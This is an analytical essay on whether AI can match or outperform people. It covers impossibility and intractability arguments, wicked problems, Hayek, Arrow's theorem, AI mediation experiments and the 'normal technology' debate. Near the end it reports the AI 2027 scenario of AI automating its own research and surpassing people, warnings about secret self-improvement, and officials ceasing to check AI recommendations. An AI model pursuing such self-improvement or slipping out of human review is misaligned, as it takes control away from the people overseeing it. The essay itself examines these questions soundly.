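These arguments would matter little if machines could do what people do without copying them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any mathematician, and its designers needed no theory of how mathematicians think. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to showing that no ladder can reach the moon while overlooking rockets.

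Today's AI is a poor copy of human intelligence. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI can teach psychologists about learning, notes that these systems train on far more data than any person encounters, learn by methods with no known counterpart in biology, and fail in ways that people don't. These differences are a problem for anyone who wants to use AI as a theory of the mind, but they don't prevent a machine from doing a job better than a person.

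The book's definition of human-level AI, which the Astral Codex Ten review quotes, allows for such machines. A machine qualifies if its intelligence equals a human's, or if it can "cope with problems that arise" in the human world about as adequately as people do. The second criterion concerns only results. The argument therefore depends entirely on step 2, the claim that emulation is the only route.

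Landgrebe and Smith do argue for step 2. They hold that a computer could cope with the complex systems around us, such as the weather and the stock market, only by modelling them, and that no model is good enough. Simon doubts that people meet so demanding a standard. People deal with hurricanes without understanding them completely, and their best tools for doing so are imperfect computer models. If using such models counts as coping, machines can cope too, and if it doesn't, people can't cope either.

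Landgrebe and Smith apply the same double standard to driverless cars, which they say need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", though no human driver has it. Rapaport would instead compare how many serious accidents driverless cars and human drivers have. He also argues that leaving things out is part of thinking, because an animal that attended to everything could not act, so an incomplete model may be what a machine needs.

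Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people cope largely without models. In their 2026 paper, they argue that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and that nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it. This is a serious difficulty for skills such as comforting a patient or judging how firmly to grip an egg. But engineers can try to gather the data by recording skilled people at work or letting robots practise, and this argument gives no mathematical reason why they must fail.

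Simon also distinguishes two meanings of "emulation". Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, the argument might rule out an accurate digital copy of one person's mind without ruling out a new mind of the same general kind. It is therefore a much stronger argument against uploading people into computers than against building machines that outperform them.

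If intelligence requires complexity, a computer might be able to supply it. Simon's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules and form patterns that move, grow and collide. He argues that a system like this can have all seven properties inside the simulation, and that neural networks show several of them during training. He notes that scientists still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is.

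### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Defenders of AI often cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the right network may exist without training ever finding it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that training cannot find it, because learning human-like behaviour from data is "intractable". Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation.

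A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An intractable problem may need something like 2ⁿ steps. That is about a thousand when *n* is 10, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe when *n* is 300.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She must find a program, below some maximum size, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If people would take only one of four possible actions, chance is 25%, and the program must beat that by at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*, where *n* measures how long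 a description the situations need. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is also at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.
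2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings, and repeat the whole procedure several times. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If none does, there is none.
4. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So she has no such method.

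"Intractable" here means NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems. Almost all computer scientists believe no fast method exists for those problems, though nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in a vast number of other situations.

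*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof feeds it strings and labels from any source that a computer can sample quickly, which may look nothing like human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A method could exploit that structure and still be useless on arbitrary strings.

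To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to other tasks. Nothing in the proof depends on the data being human behaviour, so it would equally "prove" that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, into categories, which machines have done since 2012. It would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn *every* learnable pattern, which computer scientists already knew. Such results describe the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives another example, Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that training a neural network with just two hidden units and one output unit is NP-complete. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because the data they work with are rarely the worst possible.

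Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, and nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret one-time key. Guerzhoy replies that hiding the key makes this an unnatural test, and that including the person's written working might make the learning much easier. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and that question remains open.

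Language models clearly meet the theorem's minimal standard when they predict the next word in text that people wrote, although van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fall short of it. The models learn by making these predictions, and they pick the right word from tens of thousands far more often than chance. Errors might still multiply as situations get more complicated, but the theorem doesn't show that they do for human behaviour.

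A repaired proof would still be about copying human behavior. Dr. Ingenia's program scores only when it does something a person might do, so a chess program that won with a move no human would consider would fail her test.

### Predictions about conversation and novelty

Landgrebe and Smith made unusually specific predictions at an unlucky time. *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a journal symposium on their book, notes that the book came out only a few months before ChatGPT.

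Their argument relies most on language, whose mastery they consider both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. According to passages Rapaport quotes, they thought it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. They expected such systems to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, and to keep missing puns. By July 2023, Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably gave suitable replies, although he denied that it understood them. Language models in 2026 routinely explain puns and tell people in danger to call an ambulance. The 2025 edition still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language".

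Whether that chapter title is wrong depends on what "master" means. Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether language models have passed this test and whether passing would be a sign of thought. If mastery means holding a conversation about as well as most people, the title's prediction looks wrong. If it means understanding words as people do, no performance could refute the prediction, but a machine without that understanding could still be a better negotiator or teacher than a person.

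Their 2026 paper adds the prediction that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. The new mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are strong evidence against this. The machines used known techniques, but human mathematicians do too.

The paper is more persuasive about test scores. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models that scored over 70% on this test scored only about 23% on a successor, SWE-bench Pro, when it first appeared, partly because its tasks were longer and harder. But some of the flawed problems marked correct answers as wrong, which lowered the models'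 scores. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests cannot show that a capability is missing, let alone impossible.

Their prediction that no machine will ever have human social and ethical abilities is the hardest to check. A model can give tactful advice to a stranger in one conversation, but people mostly show these abilities over years, by keeping promises, repairing friendships and taking the blame.

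## The case that social problems do not yield to greater intelligence

Even a machine that matched the human mind might fail at politics. Some critics take no position on how intelligent machines will become, but deny that social problems are hard because of a shortage of intelligence. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticize a slogan of Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind: "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else." They think it reduces questions about how people should live together to technical problems for a small group of engineers.

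The critics point to three obstacles. Much of the knowledge a solution would need is unrecorded, people disagree about what they want, and whoever finds an answer still needs the authority to carry it out. If an obstacle stops people and machines equally, it limits what anyone can solve, but it is no reason to think people will stay ahead.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at Berkeley, called problems of this kind "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973). They contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, where it is clear when somebody has found the answer. Six of the ten properties they gave for wicked problems matter most here.

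| Property | In the case of homelessness |
|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | One official sees a housing shortage, another sees untreated addiction, and each description implies a different remedy |
| No stopping rule | No number of people on the street tells a city that it has finished |
| Answers are good or bad, not true or false | A new shelter helps the people who sleep there and angers some of the neighbours |
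| No final test | A scheme that works this year may push up rents five years later |
| No harmless experiments | A family that loses its home in a failed trial cannot get those years back |
| Each problem is a symptom of another | High rents cause homelessness, and planning laws help cause high rents |

Rittel and Webber argued against an ambition of their time, to build a planning system that would search for goals, forecast events, simulate policies, monitor the results and correct its own errors. They thought such a system was unattainable and doubted that it was desirable. Peter Levine observes in *can AI solve “wicked problems”?* that many people now imagine AI as this kind of system.

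Some of the properties are overstated. When the article appeared, the US government had been running controlled trials of a guaranteed income for several years, so experiments on social policy were possible, if slow and expensive. Some responses to a problem can also be better than others, even if none solves it for good. No large city has abolished homelessness, but some have far less of it than others.

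That second point matters because the claim is about how AI compares with humans. Mayors and ministers also face problems with all ten properties, and they often fail. If an AI's housing plan left half as many people on the street as a mayor's plan, the AI would have outperformed the mayor, even though homelessness remained.

The comparison still requires a standard, and a problem is wicked partly because people have not agreed on one. If the machine's plan houses more people but bulldozes a neighbourhood that the mayor's plan would have saved, residents can reasonably disagree about which plan is better. The machine's plan is clearly better only if it is better by every standard the parties care about, or by one they agreed on beforehand.

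### The charge of reductionism

Siddarth and colleagues criticize AI companies for treating intelligence as something that sits inside a single machine. They argue that intelligence is "social and relational", and that people solve problems by communicating, cooperating and building on a shared memory. They cite research on cultural evolution which found that anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly when they lacked institutions for passing on knowledge.

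This is a good reason to compare machines with organisations as well as individuals, but a weaker reason to expect machines to do worse, because many copies of an AI system can also exchange messages and share a memory. Siddarth and colleagues accept that machines "do and will exceed human capabilities" in many areas, but object to making that the goal when technology could instead help people work together.

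Siddarth and colleagues also complain that AI developers turn complex issues into optimisation problems. Social media companies wanted satisfied customers, but satisfaction is hard to measure, so they built systems that maximised clicks and other signs of engagement. Engagement turned out to be a poor stand-in for satisfaction, and the researchers blame the systems for making politics angrier. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once somebody optimises for it.

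The example is sound, but people do the same thing without computers. Schools teach to the test, and police forces try to raise their arrest figures. Developers also no longer have to write a formula for every task, since a language model can take a request in ordinary words, including exceptions and changes of mind. But they still train these models partly on scores, so the problem now arises in training rather than in specifying each task.

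Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more general argument in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence, Science and the Limits of Knowledge*. He calls all usable AI "engineered reduction" because engineers strip each problem down to what a machine can represent and compute. For example, Deep Blue worked with chess positions, and language models work with tokens, which are fragments of text. Larson asks whether some domains of intelligence can't be reduced this way at all.

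Social problems may resist greater intelligence, but his examples don't show that they do. A peace treaty is complex, yet it can be written as a string of letters. A social problem would count against machines if nobody could put its important features into words, pictures or measurements.

### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that economic life depends heavily on knowledge that no central authority has. He was answering economists who thought a planning board could run an economy efficiently. He agreed that if the board had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But he argued that the information exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the minds of millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which steamers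 are about to sail half empty.

Statistics do not solve this, Hayek argued, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters. Prices do much better. Suppose a tin mine closes:

1. The firms that bought from it look for tin elsewhere and bid up the price.
2. Other users see the higher price and use less tin, or switch to a substitute.
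3. The substitute becomes scarcer and its price rises too, so its users also economise.

Almost none of these people need to know that a mine has closed. Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could have reached the same result. His planner lacks information, and a more intelligent planner with the same information would do little better.

More facts may not be enough if the causes of a social problem vary from case to case. *The limits to AI knowledge*, an essay on social complexity, uses unemployment as an example. Rising wages may cause unemployment when combined with new technology in one country and with higher taxes on employers in another. In a third country, energy costs may cause it, and wages play no part. These patterns also change over time.

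Machine learning is good at finding combinations of causes if it has enough cases. But if ten conditions matter and each is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. There are only about 200 countries, so most combinations have no example today. Records of regions and past decades help, although a pattern from 1975 may no longer hold. A machine can learn more than an economist from the same history, but it too has no data on combinations that have never occurred.

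The main reply to Hayek is that AI changes which knowledge can be transferred. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI turns some tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but can't easily explain, into data that others can copy. They add that it also lets a headquarters process far more information at once.

Their evidence begins well before modern AI. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a program to schedule each shop's dough mixing, baking and free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers then decided what each store would stock.

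Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give a model with one headquarters and two local managers. If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the managers should own their shops, as Hayek would expect. If it can, central ownership is certain to produce more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which the yield from an extra bit of effort rises when headquarters runs both shops together, and α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the yield by more than 60%. In a larger chain, the threshold also depends on how many shops headquarters can keep track of. In a chain of ten with the same α, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can track five shops, but only about 1.25 if it can track all ten.

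Retail is a favourable case, because tills record every sale and the owner knows that the aim is profit. A social worker's sense of which aunt could take in a child is much harder to collect. People may also have reasons to withhold what they know, as a tenant with an illegal lodger does, and greater intelligence does not oblige them to tell the truth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people are still better at reading faces and voices and at handling rare situations, but expect this advantage to shrink.

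Hayek's argument is against central control, and machines need not be centralised. He wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot", and a machine could be on the spot too. An AI system that manages one building, talks to its tenants every day and watches local prices would have the kind of knowledge he described. The need for such knowledge currently favours people in many jobs because of where they are and who trusts them, but machines could gain those advantages.

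Relying on machines could also reduce the supply of knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who study a question for their own purposes also add to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Good personal advice from AI gives them less reason to study. If they cut back sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice stays good. This result depends on people producing the general knowledge. Machines that did their own research would weaken the result only if they could find out what people now learn by living and working in a place.

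### When people want different things

Even if people knew everything, they would still have different aims. Suppose a town has one empty site and three plans for it: a park (A), housing (B) and a school (C). Three equal-sized groups of residents rank the plans as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

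Suppose a town must choose between a park, housing and a school, and its residents fall into three equal groups. Groups 1 and 3 prefer the park to housing, groups 1 and 2 prefer housing to a school, and groups 2 and 3 prefer a school to the park. Whichever plan the town picks, two thirds of the residents would prefer the same alternative. No calculation can find a plan that a majority prefers to each of the others, because no such plan exists.

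The outcome may then depend on who runs the meeting. If the chair puts A against B first, A wins that vote and then loses to C. If the chair starts with B against C, A wins in the end, and if the chair starts with C against A, B does. A chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three plans by choosing the order of the votes.

In this example, each plan is one group's first choice, another's second and another's third, so even a cleverer voting rule will produce a tie if it treats the groups alike and the plans alike.

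The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
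- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Groups can still make decisions despite Arrow's theorem. A town can adopt a rule that breaks one of the theorem's conditions, but deciding which one to give up is a choice about values. Many real disputes also avoid cycles. If the only question is how much to spend, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's ideal beats every alternative in a majority vote. A group could also measure how strongly people feel and add up the results, but this rewards exaggeration and requires a judgement about how much each person's feelings should count.

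The theorem applies equally to a superintelligence and a town council. But it does not imply that they are equally good at inventing new options, and a new option can break the cycle. Suppose somebody designs a plan D, with a small school, some flats and a playground, and every group ranks it second. D then beats each of A, B and C by two to one. Such a plan may not exist, but a machine that could search thousands of designs and predict how residents would react to them might find one that the council missed.

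### Experiments with AI mediators

Researchers have tested something close to this. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system of language models at Google DeepMind that writes statements a divided group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions of debate. It works as follows:

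1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds an election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The members rank the drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system revises it in the same way.

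To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater average length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

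The machine's win is modest, because the human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The machine was faster, taking seconds rather than minutes.

The experiments also measured whether groups ended up less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase among other participants who only read each other's opinions. But views converged similarly in the rounds that the human mediators won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the machine.

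Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for making asylum easier, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not shift. Some later accounts overstate how representative the study was. For example, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, when most came from an online recruitment platform.

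Endorsing a statement is also much easier than accepting a loss. Nobody in these groups had to pay a tax or live beside a new prison afterwards, and people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In an earlier trial, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on policy.

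Later work has moved towards direct conflicts and larger groups. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediation, human mediation and no mediation in disputes between a buyer and a seller. The study found what its title states, but its human mediators were again workers from an online platform, so AI mediators have still not been tested against professionals.

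Machines should have the clearest advantage over human mediators in large groups, since no human can read a thousand essays and reply the same afternoon. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level; otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody held. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a system seeking approval from a huge group may produce a short, bland statement. Nobody has yet shown that the results from groups of five hold for a thousand.

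Critics also object to the aim of maximising consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that this aim may conflict with deliberation, in which people are supposed to reason with one another for themselves. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never wanted debate to be organised around reaching consensus. In the experiments, participants wrote to the machine and did not talk to each other. This spared them social pressure but gave them no chance to build the trust that a real agreement may need later.

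*Habermolt* (2026) goes a step further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI mediators can already combine hundreds of opinions, so the remaining limit is how much time people will spend reading and writing. Using representatives would save a lot of effort, but it leaves open why anyone should feel bound by a bargain they neither made nor read.

### The authority to act

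Legitimacy is the accepted right to decide for other people, and people do not gain it by being correct. A barrister who is far more able than the judge still cannot overrule the judge.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) give the example of the American system for allocating donor kidneys, which once ranked patients by time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Patients and others objected that this could be unfair to older people and ignored how urgently some needed a kidney. It took twenty years and many rounds of public consultation to replace the system with a ten-variable formula, which doctors and patient groups praised. A capable AI could propose a ten-variable formula in minutes and might greatly shorten the consultation. But a patient who moves down the list has more reason to accept a formula that people like her helped to write.

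Levine asked ChatGPT about wicked problems, and it replied that AI can optimise for values but "cannot choose them in a legitimate way". He is not convinced, and compares AI to a social institution, such as a market or a body of law, which turns a vast number of human decisions into results that no individual worked out. People accept answers from such institutions, so they might accept them from AI, although he suspects that AI's rules are worse.

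Accountability is a harder problem. The think tank Chatham House argues that an AI system can never be "held accountable" the way a person can. Voters can remove a minister, and the fear of losing office may keep the minister honest. Voters could also choose to switch off an AI system, and courts could make its owner pay damages, which would put the pressure on the people who chose to use it. We already treat officials who rely on a formula in roughly this way. Even so, some people would refuse AI mediation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that willingness to accept it can be much lower in certain groups, regardless of the quality of the results.

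Of the three obstacles, only this one applies to machines because they are machines. It limits what they are allowed to do but has little bearing on how well they would do it. People can also lift the limit by handing decisions over to machines, as they did with the kidney formula.

People may hand decisions to AI without ever choosing to. Levine worries that we will accept AI's answers to wicked problems because they come instantly and cheaply and our own are not clearly better. If a council's officers need three weeks to check each recommendation, and the recommendations are usually sound, they will probably stop checking. The council would then be voting through whatever the AI recommended.

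## The case that institutions, not machine ability, set the limits

Councils may also take decades to let AI recommend anything important, however good its recommendations would be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect most organisations to be this slow. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually and stayed under human control.

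In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI's effects will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and they do not expect AI to stop improving. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. The table adapts a version from Narayanan's World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, and uses legal research as an example.

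| Stage | What happens | In legal research | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | A language model can read case law | Researchers crowd into fashionable ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | A search tool cites only real cases | Reliability takes much longer than a good demonstration |
| Adoption | People decide to use the products | A lawyer learns when to trust the tool | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
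| Diffusion | Use spreads and organisations adapt | Firms stop billing by the hour, and courts change their filing rules | Firms, laws and customs have to change |

The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop. Better software lets them drive in harder conditions, and the data they collect there improve the software. But a chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, while a car's mistakes can injure people. Developers therefore had to move cars onto harder roads gradually, which took more than two decades.

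The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to the essay, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs too much data, and that future AI may need less.

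Teenagers learning to drive already have sixteen years' practice at seeing and moving, but nobody has shown that machines can't learn from less data than they use now. Even if machines learned faster, companies would still have to prove that their cars are safe. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so a company would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show directly that its cars kill fewer people.

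Diffusion can take the longest. At first, factory owners used large electric motors to turn the same shafts that steam engines had turned, and they gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they rearranged their factories around small motors on each machine. Some organisations never make such changes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

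### An alarm that failed in hospitals

Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

Bjarnason reports in *AI in healthcare* that one health system's sepsis tool raised about 30 false alarms for every true one. The tool became useful only when the health system sent the warnings to a dedicated team, which decided when to alert the people treating the patient.

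Another tool, Sepsis Watch, ran for two and a half years as a pilot in Duke's emergency department. According to research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, such tools require "repair work", including new routines so that staff can act on the predictions.

These examples show that good test results don't guarantee good results on a ward, and that the same software can be useless or useful depending on who receives its output. They are weaker evidence that institutions hold back capable machines. Epic's tool missed most sepsis cases because it predicted poorly outside its tests, and a better model would miss fewer.

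### AI that spreads without permission

The AI Futures Project regards sepsis predictors as outdated tools from the 2010s. A hospital had to buy such a tool, connect it to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group therefore expects the most aggressive users to set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

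Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to describe the same behaviour in the same kind of doctor, so neither establishes how fast medicine was changing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that "deployment is not diffusion". In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

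The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance. In April 2025, journalists noticed that new American tariffs resembled the formula that popular chatbots gave when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied using AI, but if an official had used it, one short session could have affected world trade.

Hospitals have since bought far more AI. According to *The deployment has already happened* (2026), CommonSpirit Health runs about 250 AI tools across more than 150 hospitals, and Banner Health has given a chatbot to 55,000 employees. These figures indicate how widely AI is available but don't measure how much it has changed employees' work.

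Regulation is also patchier than the essay's examples suggest. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, reviews some diagnostic algorithms. But Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that the FDA's authority does not cover administrative software, wellness apps or many of the tools that advise doctors. A mental-health chatbot can reach millions of people before anyone has shown it is safe.

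The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also offer little argument against rapid adoption inside AI companies, which need nobody's permission to use their own models for research. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this use is already speeding up research.

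The group has weaker grounds for expecting a superintelligence to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Private use of AI speeds up only the work the user controls. A lawyer can draft a brief in minutes with AI, but the court still sets the hearing date, and the other side has AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition in law to use up much of the gain, as each side produces more for the other to answer.

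### Power, tools and the human team

Narayanan and Kapoor reject some forecasters' picture of intelligence as a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and future machines far above them. They think that society should worry about power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that people get it from technology. A hunter-gatherer 50,000 years ago had much the same brain as a modern engineer but could not have built a dam. If AI is one more tool, improving it makes people more powerful.

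The AI Futures Project compares the complaint about scales to a 2017 joke paper, which argued that no machine could be larger than a human because size has no single definition. A snake may be longer than a person but much thinner, but a jumbo jet is bigger than a person by any sensible measure. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a later response, adds that people needed intelligence to invent their tools. The most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, but they can hire physicists. AI could also hire people and other AI systems.

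Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone is not power, since a brilliant adviser with no money or staff may change nothing. But this protects people only while they withhold money and staff from AI systems. A company that expects an AI system to make better decisions has a reason to give it a budget.

They also argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is roughly true "by construction", because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team of people and AI.

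After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that these teams beat the strongest computers, but according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human in a chess team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they consider chess unusual because fast calculation matters so much in it.

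A person can weaken a team even when speed doesn't matter. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of a machine's decisions. She corrects half of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 3% of its correct decisions.

| Machine's accuracy | Mistakes before review | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she adds | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |

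She helps the weaker machine a great deal but nearly doubles the error rate of the stronger one, although her own skill is the same in both rows. She could do less damage by overruling only when she is sure, but then she would seldom overrule the stronger machine. At ten minutes a decision, the 1,000 checks also take her 21 eight-hour days.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, by specifying what it should do, auditing it before use and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. They do not want people to approve every step, and avoiding those approvals removes most of the delay. Under this arrangement, the machine still does the job the person used to do.

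### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, both camps published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Their eleven points of agreement include these:

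- Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology, and industries will hand tasks over gradually.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.
- AI systems may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight on an ordinary website.
- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so current AI should not control critical systems.
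- Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They shared the expectation that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the proofs of 2026 showed this to be wrong more than two years before that date.

The second point is a large concession, because it makes the dispute depend on whether strong AGI is coming soon. AI 2027 says it is more likely than not to arrive within a decade, once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop.

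### The position in November 2026

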